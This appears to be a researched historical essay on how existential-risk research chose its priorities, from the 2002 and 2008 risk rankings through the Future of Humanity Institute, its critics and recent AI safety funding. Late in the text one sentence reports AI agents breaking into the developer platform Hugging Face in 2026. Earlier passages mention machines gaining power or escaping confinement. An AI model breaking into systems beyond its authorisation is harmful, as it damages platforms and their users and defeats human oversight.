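| All wars | 30% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 10% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 1% | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | Not asked | 19% |

The participants thought war was much more likely than AI to kill a billion people, but slightly less likely to kill everyone. They thought a superintelligent machine that killed a billion people would probably kill the rest too. These opinions closely match Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments, and they would justify far more work on both technologies than anyone was doing.

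But the people who answered had chosen to spend four days at a conference on global catastrophes, and anyone who thought the subject foolish would probably not have come. Most of them worked on dangers other than AI, so the 5% estimate for AI was largely a guess by people outside the field. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, though some people may have meant a blank as zero. They advised readers to take the results with "a grain of salt". The survey is good evidence of what this community believed in 2008 but poor evidence of how large the dangers were.

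A much more careful exercise in 2022 produced lower numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies prediction, recruited 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. They spent months making estimates and trying to persuade one another, with prizes for good work. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 6% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. For extinction caused by AI, AI specialists said 3% and superforecasters 0.38%. Both groups still thought AI was more likely to kill everyone than nuclear war or an engineered disease.

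After months of argument, the two groups' estimates were almost as far apart as before. Selection was still a problem, because the institute had found some of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk, and the superforecasters had earned their reputations on questions that resolved within a year or two. On one of the tournament's short-range questions, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Two companies' systems did so in July of that year. This is a reason to be wary of the lowest estimates for AI, though predicting a mathematics score is very different from predicting extinction.

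*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on the risks of AI, defends the use of such rough opinions. Decision-makers must use imprecise and disputed probabilities whenever doing nothing is also a choice. In the 2000s, officials who waited for a firm number on nanotechnology or machine intelligence in practice treated the risk as zero, a lower estimate than almost any expert survey has supported since.

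## How did the gap shape what the new organisations worked on?

The founders of the new organisations argued, with good reason, for studying emerging technologies because these carried much of the danger and hardly anyone was working on them. But most of the founders had been interested in the technologies for years before they made this argument, and money affected much of what they did. The Future of Humanity Institute spent its first years largely on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became its main subject only after one chapter of a planned book grew far beyond its original length.

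### The argument for neglected dangers

The argument starts from the idea that people should put their effort where one more person or pound does the most good. Many people already work on established dangers, so a newcomer adds little. Emerging technologies carry much of the risk but have very few people working on them, so a small group should work on those instead.

Suppose that 5,000 people work on preventing nuclear war and ten on preventing a nanotechnology disaster, and that doubling the number on either problem would remove 1% of the danger from it. Doubling would take 5,000 newcomers for nuclear war and ten for nanotechnology. If nuclear war is five times as dangerous, each newcomer would still do 100 times as much good by working on nanotechnology.

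The example assumes that the ten people have something useful to do. If it is too early to design a defence against machines that nobody can build yet, 20 people will achieve no more than ten. The example also treats nuclear war as one problem, although hardly anyone in that large field was studying nuclear winter. The argument therefore supports working on neglected problems where progress is possible, and in the 2000s some of those problems involved very old dangers.

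Skills also mattered, because a philosopher or a programmer could have done little to help guard Russian plutonium but might have contributed to a subject with no experts.

### Bostrom's ranking

*Existential Risks* (2002) contains most of this argument, though Bostrom did not set it out in this form. He listed the "comparative neglect of the whole area" among the features that made existential risks a special category, and counted a risk as more serious if people could do something about it. He thought it would be a mistake to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25%, and believed most of the danger came from advanced technology.

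Bostrom ranked the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, from what he thought most probable to least. He offered the order tentatively, as a basis for discussion. The table lists them in that order, with what he recommended or hoped for in each case.

| Rank | Cause of extinction | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | Build defences first, agree a global strategy, use force as a last resort |
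| 2 | Nuclear war | Nothing to add to the existing work |
| 3 | The world is a computer simulation and someone shuts it down | None |
| 4 | Badly programmed superintelligence | No specific safety programme |
| 5 | Genetically engineered disease | Speed up vaccines, drugs and sensors, and delay weapons |
| 6 | Nanotechnology accident | Careful engineering |
| 7 | Something unforeseen | None |
| 8 | Physics disaster | A public watchdog that could order reviews of experiments in advance |
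| 9 | Natural disease | More monitoring, stockpiles and quarantine rehearsals |
| 10 | Asteroid or comet | More money for existing surveys |
| 11 | Runaway global warming | Future technology, he hoped |

The effect of the gap is clearest for nuclear war. Bostrom thought nuclear war was more likely to cause extinction than superintelligence or an engineered virus, but he called reducing the risk "a well-recognized priority" and left it to the people already working on it. He gave it far less space than its probability alone would have justified.

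Asteroids fit the argument less well. They were near the bottom of the list and already had a search programme, but Bostrom still wanted more money for it because some of the lesser risks could be reduced cheaply. His advice on disease was also mostly to do more of what health agencies already did.

His treatment of superintelligence is the most surprising, given what came later. He wanted it to arrive early and, apart from a general call for more research on existential risks, proposed no work on making it safe.

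### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom had this preference because of an idea he called differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the defences arrive first. He doubted that anyone could permanently ban a technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, since a few violations do limited harm, but not for self-replicating machines. However, governments and funders might still influence which inventions come first.

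If a replicating weapon arrived in 2040 and a shield against it in 2050, the world would be defenceless for ten years. Delaying the weapon by five years and finishing the shield five years sooner would eliminate that period, even though both inventions would still be made.

Bostrom expected a superintelligent machine to speed up all research on nanotechnology, which would shorten the time between the development of nanotechnology weapons and defences against them. It could also advise people on policy. He thought that developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer, and that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway. So he listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting, along with surveillance, information technology and ways of making people more intelligent.

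This reasoning works only if the superintelligent machine is safe, or at least if waiting would not make it much safer. Yudkowsky soon came to think that the safety work would take a long time and had hardly begun, in which case an early arrival would be very bad. Putting defences first would then mean finishing the safety research before building the machine.

The principle is also hard to apply when the same work helps both attackers and defenders, as biologists had found with mousepox. Bostrom regarded such work as neutral for security, unless responsible countries did it and stayed ahead of their enemies. This leaves open who decides which countries are responsible.

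He was prepared to go much further than research policy. If a country insisted on developing assemblers without adequate regulation, and the danger to everyone was great enough, he thought other countries might have to attack it first. He wanted people to discuss this in advance, because democracies would find it hard to act against a danger no one had yet seen. The threat of such an attack could encourage countries to hide their research, which would make the monitoring he wanted harder.

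### An "okay" outcome

Bostrom proposed that people who want to benefit humanity as a whole should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He called this rule Maxipok. Someone following it would choose a policy that gives humanity a 95% chance of avoiding such a disaster over one that gives a 94% chance but would make everyone twice as rich.

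Maxipok differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Humanity might be destroyed tomorrow whatever anyone does, so every action has extinction as its worst result. Bostrom joked that under maximin everyone should therefore start partying. Maxipok avoids this problem because it is based on how likely the disaster is under each choice. Bostrom did not treat maxipok as an absolute rule, since people have other moral aims.

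Under the rule, a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people would count as an "okay" outcome if civilisation recovered. Anyone who followed the rule would therefore concentrate on dangers that might kill everyone, even if a war that people would survive was just as neglected. This is a reason, apart from neglect, why Bostrom and his colleagues gave so much attention to replicators and superintelligence, and it would have applied even if many people had already been working on them.

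### Lifeboat and the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies

The Lifeboat Foundation, which the American Eric Klien founded in the early 2000s, had the grandest plans. It listed a NanoShield against self-replicating machines and other tiny weapons, a BioShield against pandemics and biological attacks, and an InternetShield against attacks on computer networks. Another programme would use surveillance to find terrorists before they struck. In case all this failed, the foundation also wanted to encourage people to settle in space.

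"State of Existential Risk in 2007", a post on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog, argued that existing institutions had little incentive to reduce existential risks except as a side effect. But the foundation did not limit itself to what others had neglected. For example, the American government already had its own Project BioShield. A small charity could not build most of what Lifeboat proposed, so its plans are better evidence of its supporters' worries than of work done.

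Bostrom and the bioethicist James Hughes founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) in the United States in 2004. Its main purpose was to promote technologies that would make people freer, healthier and happier. In *planning for disaster* (April 2006), a blogger who had been discussing the IEET's policies with Hughes suggested that it might add catastrophes as a "supplementary policy domain", and cited Bostrom's warnings about technology. That year the IEET launched Securing the Future, a programme to identify and argue for global solutions to threats to civilisation. Its three other programmes dealt with human rights, longer lives, and how films and books portray future people and machines.

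Catastrophic risk remained a side interest at IEET. Its July 2008 newsletter, *EMERGENCE*, reported on a conference in Oxford about the end of civilisation and announced a follow-up meeting. It also listed 17 recent articles, six of which were one writer's replies to a set of essays criticising transhumanism.

The IEET organised the follow-up with Lifeboat and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. It took place in Mountain View, California, on 14 November 2008, and its theme was how to build a civilisation that could withstand disasters. IEET's *Reports from Global Catastrophic Risks conference in Mountain View CA* (2008) lists 12 talks. One was about asteroids, and in another Martin Hellman, a retired Stanford engineer, analysed the risk that nuclear deterrence might fail. Four were about nanotechnology or closely related work, though two of these dealt with using tiny devices for surveillance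 and for controlling the weather. The other six covered broader subjects, such as political extremism and international government.

None of the 12 titles mentioned machine intelligence. Yudkowsky spoke, but about biases in judging risk. If the three organisers had chosen topics only because others neglected them, they would probably have asked him to speak about machine intelligence instead.

### Martin's money

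Bostrom came to Oxford as a postdoctoral fellow in 2003. According to *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025), he learned from Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, that James Martin planned to fund research on the future. Bostrom made his case to the university's fundraising office. Institute legend has it that he won Martin over at a donor dinner, but Bostrom remembers no single turning point.

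In 2005 Martin gave the university more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. By Sandberg's figures, the Future of Humanity Institute received £1.3 million from Martin's school between 2006 and 2012, which is about £200,000 a year and less than 2% of the gift.

Martin believed that the twenty-first century would make or break humanity. His school had other institutes for specific problems and expected Bostrom's to look for long-term issues that cut across them. Bostrom's staff also argued early on about how to choose their subjects. Sandberg recalls that they decided to leave many worthy topics to other people, or to the future, and to work where their "marginal benefit was greatest", which is almost exactly the argument from neglect.

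However, Sandberg wrote that in 2024, when the reasoning had become much more familiar. Bostrom gave a slightly different account in the institute's first progress report, in April 2006. He described an "opportunistic research agenda" that favoured questions open to analysis, where new insights would most help humanity navigate its future. He did not mention how many other people were already working on those questions.

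### The 2008 conference and book

The institute held its Global Catastrophic Risks conference in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008. According to the University of Oxford's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference 2008*, leading experts gave an overview of the main dangers and discussed the methods their fields shared. The speakers included Mangano on particle accelerators, Wiener on why societies fail to learn from rare disasters, and Hughes on the long history of people expecting the end of the world. Yudkowsky also spoke, but AI was only one of several subjects. Sandberg considers the conference an important step in turning scattered specialists into an academic community.

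According to the Future of Humanity Institute's record, academics and policymakers held a workshop the next day, 21 July, on what governments, especially the British one, could do immediately to make society better able to withstand catastrophes. Crispin Tickell, a former British ambassador to the United Nations, chaired the workshop.

The conference also launched the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. After eight background chapters, Bostrom and Cirkovic divided the dangers into three parts by whether they came from nature, unintended consequences of human activity or hostile acts.

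| Part | Chapters | Subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risks from nature | 3 | Supervolcanoes; asteroids and comets; exploding stars and other radiation from space |
| Risks from unintended consequences | 5 | Climate change; pandemics; artificial intelligence; physics experiments; social collapse |
| Risks from hostile acts | 5 | Nuclear war; nuclear terrorism; biotechnology; nanotechnology; totalitarianism |

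Only three of these 13 chapters are mainly about emerging technologies, or four counting the one on physics experiments. Eight are about long-recognised dangers, and the chapter on social collapse applies to almost any of them. This selection does not reflect the new groups' view that nuclear war and asteroids already had enough attention.

The editors had good reason to include both, because they wanted to compare dangers, which hardly anyone else was doing, and needed the established ones for the comparison. Famous subjects and well-known specialists probably also made the book more respectable.

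The gap shows more clearly in the choice of authors than in the choice of subjects. The editors could ask an astronomer to write about asteroids and an arms-control analyst to write about nuclear war. They turned to Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for the chapter on artificial intelligence, and to Phoenix and Treder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology for the one on nanotechnology. Both chapters came from people whose organisations existed to warn about the danger, because almost nobody else had studied it. Two academic specialists in biosecurity, by contrast, wrote the chapter on biotechnology.

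### Why the institute studied human enhancement

Catastrophic risk was only part of the institute's work. According to the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom named three lines of research at its opening event: human enhancement, global catastrophic risks, and better methods for thinking about very large questions. Much of the institute's early work was on enhancement. It ran workshops on improving memory and concentration, and by 2011 its most cited article was Bostrom and Sandberg's on the methods and ethics of cognitive enhancement.

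The European Union's grant explains some of this, because Bostrom's staff had to produce what they had promised. Sandberg says they tried to use the project as cover for the questions that interested them more. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books. That is a lot for such a small group, but Sandberg admits that a fair part may have been written to satisfy grants. He quotes someone at the institute who wrote online that, without enough private donations, "we have to chase academic funding pots", and who worried that donors would then hold the less relevant work against the institute.

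Bostrom would have studied enhancement without the grant, though the grant probably led him to do more of it. He had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 to promote the use of technology to improve human beings. His 2002 paper had also recommended making people more intelligent as a way to reduce many risks at once, so he could see enhancement research as part of his work on risk.

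By about 2010 the institute was winding this work down, because plenty of academics had become interested in the ethics of enhancement and the technology looked unlikely to change much in the next few years compared with AI or a global catastrophe. Sandberg says the institute usually found an overlooked topic, showed that progress was possible, attracted other people to it and moved on. This practice fits the argument from neglect well, but the institute was not always free to follow it. Between 2013 and 2016 it took £0.9 million from the insurance company Amlin to study the danger of many insurers relying on the same models. Sandberg thought the research was useful but "not a natural fit".

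### How a chapter became *Superintelligence*

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risks in general, with one chapter on AI. According to Sandberg, Bostrom found the problem of machines that improve themselves much deeper and wider than he had expected. The chapter kept growing until it became a separate project, and he dropped the rest of the book to finish it. *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and became a bestseller.

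The institute changed along with the book. In January 2011 it held its first conference devoted to AI and gave the participants an early draft of the book. Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the AI company DeepMind, spoke there. The institute hired Stuart Armstrong that year and Daniel Dewey the next to do technical research on AI safety.

The chapter on superintelligence probably grew partly because the subject had been neglected. If Bostrom had started with the chapter on asteroids, he could have summarised decades of work by astronomers in 30 pages. For superintelligence, he had to work out many of the basic questions himself, such as how a machine might gain power and whether people could keep it confined. This is an inference from the state of the two fields, as neither Sandberg nor Bostrom has described the choice that way.

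But neglect does not explain why the institute chose AI over nanotechnology, because hardly anyone was working on the dangers of either. Nor do its own risk estimates. Bostrom had ranked the misuse of nanotechnology first in 2002 and superintelligence fourth, and participants in his 2008 conference still rated nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI as equally likely to cause extinction. The institute also had Drexler on its staff by the early 2010s, so it could just as easily have focused on nanotechnology.

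Ough links the change to progress in AI, which was recovering from a long slump in the early 2010s. That progress may well have kept the institute interested in AI, especially since nobody was close to building an assembler. But it cannot have been the original reason if Bostrom started the book in 2009, because the results that convinced most researchers of the power of large neural networks came in 2012.

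Money does not explain the beginning of the change either, because the large grants for AI safety arrived after the book. In 2015 the institute's researchers received $1.8 million from the first round of grants by the Future of Life Institute, an American charity, and Open Philanthropy gave £13.3 million in 2018. Martin's school had earlier provided another £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014 to study the social effects of future technology. Bostrom and his colleagues could use that money to work on AI, but they could have used it for nanotechnology too. Funding limited the institute's work on its preferred subjects in the early years and later helped it do much more on one it had already chosen.

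### Shared interests and friends

Bostrom's existing interest in AI better explains why it was chosen. He had studied AI as a student, and in 1998 he published a paper on how soon superintelligence might arrive. He had also known Yudkowsky for years. Both belonged to the Extropians, an online transhumanist community that Bostrom joined in the 1990s and that also included Sandberg and Drexler. Yudkowsky kept sending Bostrom arguments about the dangers of AI, while nobody argued as persistently for studying nuclear winter. Bostrom and Yudkowsky later wrote a paper together.

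Many of the same people were involved in all the organisations. In the acknowledgements of his 2002 paper, Bostrom thanked Brian Atkins, who had funded the Singularity Institute, and Mike Treder, who helped to found the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology later that year. He also thanked Ćirković, Freitas, Gubrud and Hanson for their comments, and Bill Joy for discussions. In 2008 Bostrom directed the Oxford institute and chaired the IEET, which had just made Ćirković a fellow. Treder spoke at the Oxford conference, wrote a chapter for the book and helped to organise the meeting in California.

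The new groups read each other's papers and went to each other's meetings, so they did not identify the gap independently. If Bostrom's ranking was wrong, the other groups were likely to share the error.

Transhumanism also helps to explain why these people noticed the gap. Nuclear specialists and public health officials had no particular reason to read *Nanosystems*, but these people had been reading about assemblers and superintelligence for years because they hoped such technologies would cure ageing and make people more intelligent. They were therefore already familiar with the technologies when they began to ask what could go wrong.

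Their enthusiasm for the technologies came before their arguments about the risks. That does not make the arguments wrong, but it could have biased their judgement in either direction. People who expected superhuman machines within their lifetimes may have been too quick to believe that such machines were dangerous, since people rarely worry about a technology they don't expect to work. But they also wanted the technologies to succeed, which gave them a motive to play down the risks, as Yudkowsky had done when he was 20.

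Others who looked for neglected dangers in the same years made different choices. Posner, who had no special attachment to nanotechnology or superintelligence, set both aside as too distant. Nunn and Turner looked for gaps in the work on nuclear weapons.

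## Was the focus on emerging technologies justified, and where did attention go afterwards?

Most critics of the early field accept that machine intelligence and engineered disease could be dangerous. They object to how its founders decided what counted as a catastrophe, and to speculative technologies drawing attention away from older, better-documented harms. Private donors have largely sided with the founders. In 2025 they probably gave more than ten times as much to AI safety as to preventing nuclear war.

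### Whose idea of a catastrophe?

In 2002 Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four kinds. A "bang" is sudden extinction. In a "crunch", people survive but never become posthuman. In a "shriek", they become posthuman but achieve only a small part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things people value. The last three make sense only with some view of what posthuman life should be like.

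Beard and Torres argue that these transhumanist hopes led the field to concentrate on a few technological risks, and that outsiders who did not share its goals had little reason to join in.

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk made a similar criticism from inside the field. They called the founders' outlook the "techno-utopian approach". It combines the utilitarianism and transhumanism behind Bostrom's definition with strong longtermism, the view that the best choice is sometimes whichever most improves the very distant future. Cremer and Kemp doubted that many people would agree with Bostrom in putting a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone.

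They had some evidence that the outlook was unusual. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men and the median age was in the early thirties. In a survey of philosophers, fewer than a quarter favoured consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp acknowledged that an unpopular view can be correct, but they thought it risky for a field that advises on behalf of all humanity to rely on one.

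Bostrom had partly answered this in 2013. He wrote that people may be confused about what is ultimately valuable, and that this is a reason to preserve humanity's ability to find out and change course. Toby Ord developed the idea in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He counted all the futures still open to humanity as part of its potential, and proposed that people first make the world safe and then spend a long time deciding together what to do with that potential. He called the second stage the Long Reflection.

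Cremer and Kemp replied that nobody can tell whether the world is safe without deciding which futures would be a loss. Ord counted a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, but someone who cares most about equality or virtue might not. Their objection holds for stagnation and many possible dystopias. Extinction is a loss whatever humanity's potential may be, so they suggested studying it separately from the question of which futures are good. Most of the founders' work would fit easily into that separate study.

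Transhumanism had more effect on the remedies. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that failing to develop a technological civilisation would itself be an existential disaster. Anyone who accepts this can favour delaying a dangerous invention, but cannot regard giving up technological progress altogether as safe.

### Counting one hazard at a time

The early researchers usually studied hazards one at a time, giving each its own chapter or probability. Disaster specialists more often study how a hazard combines with people's exposure to it, their vulnerability, and the response. Cremer and Kemp gave the example of spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. The spraying might do little harm by itself, but if a war or a volcanic eruption stopped it for years, the warming it had been preventing would happen very quickly.

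A list of separate hazards would miss how dependence on spraying could make a war more dangerous. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a major war has a 10% chance of happening this century and a 1 in 100 chance of causing civilisation to collapse if it does. The risk of collapse is then 0.1%. If the world has come to depend on spraying, and the same war now has a 1 in 10 chance of causing collapse, the risk rises to 1%. A researcher who assessed spraying separately would have missed this increase and given spraying a risk of zero.

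Cremer and Kemp also thought this method favoured speculative dangers. A researcher looking for a single cause that could kill everyone can tell a more complete story about hypothetical machines than about climate change, because much less evidence exists to contradict it. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at 1 in 10, higher than for any other danger, although he called it "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book".

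Ord defended this focus by arguing that a speculative case for a large risk can matter more than a solid case for a tiny one. He gave asteroids and comets a 1 in a million chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the same period. Even if his figure for AI were 1,000 times too high, AI would still be 100 times as dangerous as asteroids and comets. He put the risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000, so AI and nuclear war would be equally dangerous if his AI figure were only 100 times too high.

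There is also good reason to expect most of the danger to come from new technology, because humanity has survived natural hazards for far longer than it has lived with nuclear weapons or advanced biotechnology. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural hazards had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, the chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a million, so the true yearly risk is almost certainly lower. An observation selection effect weakens this argument, because people could only ever observe a history in which humanity survived. But mammal species typically last about a million years, which also suggests a low risk. Cremer and Kemp objected that people today may be vulnerable in ways that people in the Stone Age were not. That is a fair point about the collapse of civilisation but a weaker one about extinction, because there are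 now billions of people, spread across almost every climate.

Ord considered how dangers interact. He used the term "risk factor" for anything that makes existential catastrophe more likely, and his main example was war between great powers. He guessed that removing the possibility of such a war would eliminate about a tenth of the total risk, which he put at 1 in 6. That tenth is about 1.7 percentage points, more than he assigned to most of the individual hazards in his book. Cremer and Kemp still objected that he gave priority to direct risks, and doubted that anyone understood societies well enough to separate direct from indirect causes.

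The critics have the better case here, and some researchers were already working along these lines. In 2014 Seth Baum and the earth scientist Itsuki Handoh proposed studying how much environmental change human societies could absorb before suffering irreversible harm. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a non-profit that the engineer David Denkenberger helped to found in 2017, looks for food that people could produce if something blocked the sunlight. Its work would be useful after an asteroid impact, a huge volcanic eruption or a nuclear war. Such ideas had less influence than Bostrom's. By May 2021 his two main papers on existential risk had 1,046 citations between them, while a 2018 paper on vulnerability and exposure had 24, though it was much newer.

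Cremer and Kemp also asked why the field so rarely proposed banning a dangerous technology. One precedent is a 1976 treaty that banned hostile weather modification, after which military research on it seems to have largely stopped. The United States had tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supply lines, but making rain was not a very effective weapon, so governments gave up little by banning it. AI would be much harder to ban because it is already profitable. But many people in the field have since moved towards the critics' position. Yudkowsky, who was sceptical of bans in 2008, called for an international halt to developing superintelligence in a 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

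### What the field could have learned from genocide

In *Endgame Philosophy*, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods criticised the field's narrow reading. They found it callous that the caption to a graph of world population in Bostrom's 2013 paper says the Holocaust and the two world wars "scarcely register". They also saw no sign that Bostrom or others in the field had studied how Indigenous peoples responded to genocide. They cited the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who has written that many of the hardships other people fear from climate change, such as ecosystem collapse and forced relocation, have already happened to Indigenous peoples under colonial rule.

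In Bostrom's defence, he was comparing the size of events, not how wrong they were, and he had called such disasters tragic for the people affected. The 2008 book also included Caplan's chapter on totalitarianism. But these points answer the charge of callousness better than the charge of ignorance. People who study genocide have spent decades asking how governments come to plan mass killing and why other governments fail to stop it. In January 1994, three months before the Rwandan genocide began, the commander of the United Nations force there, Roméo Dallaire, warned his headquarters about preparations for mass killing. His superiors told him not to raid the weapons caches he had reported. This was real-world evidence of how institutions treat warnings of catastrophe, a subject on which the early field relied heavily on psychology experiments.

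Following the philosopher Hannah Arendt, Schuster and Woods trusted durable public institutions rather than technical solutions. They did not explain how research on genocide would help control a superhuman machine. Such research has most to offer on hostile acts and permanent dictatorship, which the new organisations studied much less than AI.

### When neglect is a poor guide

A problem may be neglected because it is unlikely or because nobody can do anything about it. An alien invasion would be extremely important, and hardly anyone is preparing for one, but there is no reason to expect one soon and little anyone could do to stop it.

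Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways to do good, tries to avoid this mistake by asking how important, tractable and neglected a problem is. Beard and Torres credit Open Philanthropy with first developing this framework. People often multiply the three scores, so a problem that nobody can make progress on gets zero however neglected it is. Many in the movement chose AI because they thought extra people and money would make more difference there than in nuclear security or climate change, not necessarily because they thought it the most likely cause of catastrophe.

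A risk may also be neglected because experts have examined it and found little to act on. This was the case with molecular nanotechnology, and Bostrom gave the experts' doubts too little weight when he ranked its misuse first in 2002. AI researchers had hardly examined the risk of losing control over superhuman machines, so their silence was a weaker reason not to work on it.

Very large estimates of how many people could live in the future make this problem worse. Bostrom used a figure of 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth. If that is right, reducing the chance of extinction by 1 in 100 million is worth 100 million lives, and almost any extinction scenario seems to deserve funding. Cremer and Kemp compared this to a thought experiment in which a stranger claims to be a wizard and promises a vast amount of happiness in exchange for your wallet. The claim is almost certainly false, but a large enough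 promise makes handing over the wallet look like a good bet. People who work on AI usually reply that an AI catastrophe is much more likely than the wizard's claim is to be true. That answers the objection for AI, but leaves open how to treat other unlikely scenarios.

In an interview reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, said his organisation's initial bet, about ten years earlier, was on "a low probability, but a really big outcome". He now thinks the early bets look prescient. Berger has an obvious interest in saying so, but he was sceptical at first. When AI agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a laboratory that Coefficient had helped to start, to analyse the breach. The incident shows that people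 needed this kind of expertise, but it doesn't show that AI will cause a catastrophe.

Sceptics were right that early money would not achieve much by itself. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that when the foundation began funding AI safety in 2015, a shortage of talented people and clear strategy held it back. The foundation mostly paid for training and small research centres. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to what became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a training programme whose first group had five fellows. The programme now takes around 100 at a time and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. According to Berger, a lack of useful research methods was the main constraint on technical work until early 2025, when shortages of funding and staff replaced it.

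This suggests that $100 million for AI safety in 2005 would have achieved very little, while $1 million might have let the work start earlier. The founders were therefore justified in working on machine intelligence as a small group, but could not have justified a large programme.

### New institutes and one large donor

The philosopher Huw Price, Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. Researchers there and at Baum's Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, founded a year earlier, worked extensively on how hazards interact, and the Cambridge centre brought in earth scientists and public policy specialists. Beard and Torres describe this as a third wave of research, less tied to a single ethical view than the work of Bostrom or the effective altruists.

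The money came mostly from effective altruists. In 2011 the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna had a foundation but did not want to hire their own research staff. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a Stanford University centre on philanthropy, that they partnered with GiveWell instead. The joint project became Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By December 2021, according to Cremer and Kemp, it had given about $196 million for work on AI risks, $99 million for biosecurity and $37 million for global catastrophic risks in general.

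Cremer and Kemp worried that a few rich people in technology and research centres in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco area had so much influence. Beard and Torres added that some scholars may have withheld criticism for fear of losing grants. Relying on a few donors was also financially risky. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX set up a fund that promised at least $100 million in its first year, much of it for AI safety and biosecurity. The exchange collapsed in November, and the fund closed with it.

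The Future of Humanity Institute closed for a different reason. By Sandberg's account, Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020, when it was still attracting large grants. The faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its final statement, the institute blamed "administrative headwinds". By then other organisations were doing much of the work it had started, so the closure damaged the field less than it would have in 2010.

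### What Congress asked for

Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became US law in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. It required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment every ten years of global catastrophic and existential risks over the following 30 years. It also required plans for protecting civilians and meeting their basic needs after a catastrophe.

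The act listed severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes and sudden, severe changes to the climate. It also included accidental or deliberate threats from emerging technologies, which the official reports of the 2000s had mostly left out. It defined existential risk as the possibility of human extinction and didn't mention lost potential, so it avoided the dispute about transhumanism.

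In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a report by the research organisation RAND, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) examined the five named hazards and chose AI to represent emerging technologies. They included engineered diseases under pandemics but did not make molecular nanotechnology one of their six subjects. They expected the danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay level or fall over the next decade, while the danger from the other four could rise. They also expected AI to make some of the other dangers worse, but they had much weaker evidence for estimating the risk from AI than for estimating how often impacts and eruptions occur.

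They also identified causes shared by several of the hazards, including the speed of technological change, weak international coordination and interactions between the hazards. This is close to what Cremer and Kemp had asked for. The assessment gave officials a shared description of the dangers but did not create an agency responsible for reducing all of them.

### Where the money goes now

AI is the largest topic in the research literature on global catastrophic risk, and it gets an even larger share of the philanthropy. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the foundation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In March 2026, Berger warned that the foundation's AI giving might not grow much that year, but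 it committed $352 million in August alone.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives rough figures for the main donors as of 1 November. Its total for 2025 is higher than the foundation's own because it includes more of Coefficient's funds.

| Funder | AI safety, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
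| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
| Total | About $570 million | About $1.85 billion |

The totals count some money twice, because some of these funders give to each other. Several of the 2026 figures are targets, and the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November. The table also leaves out what governments and AI companies spend on safety themselves.

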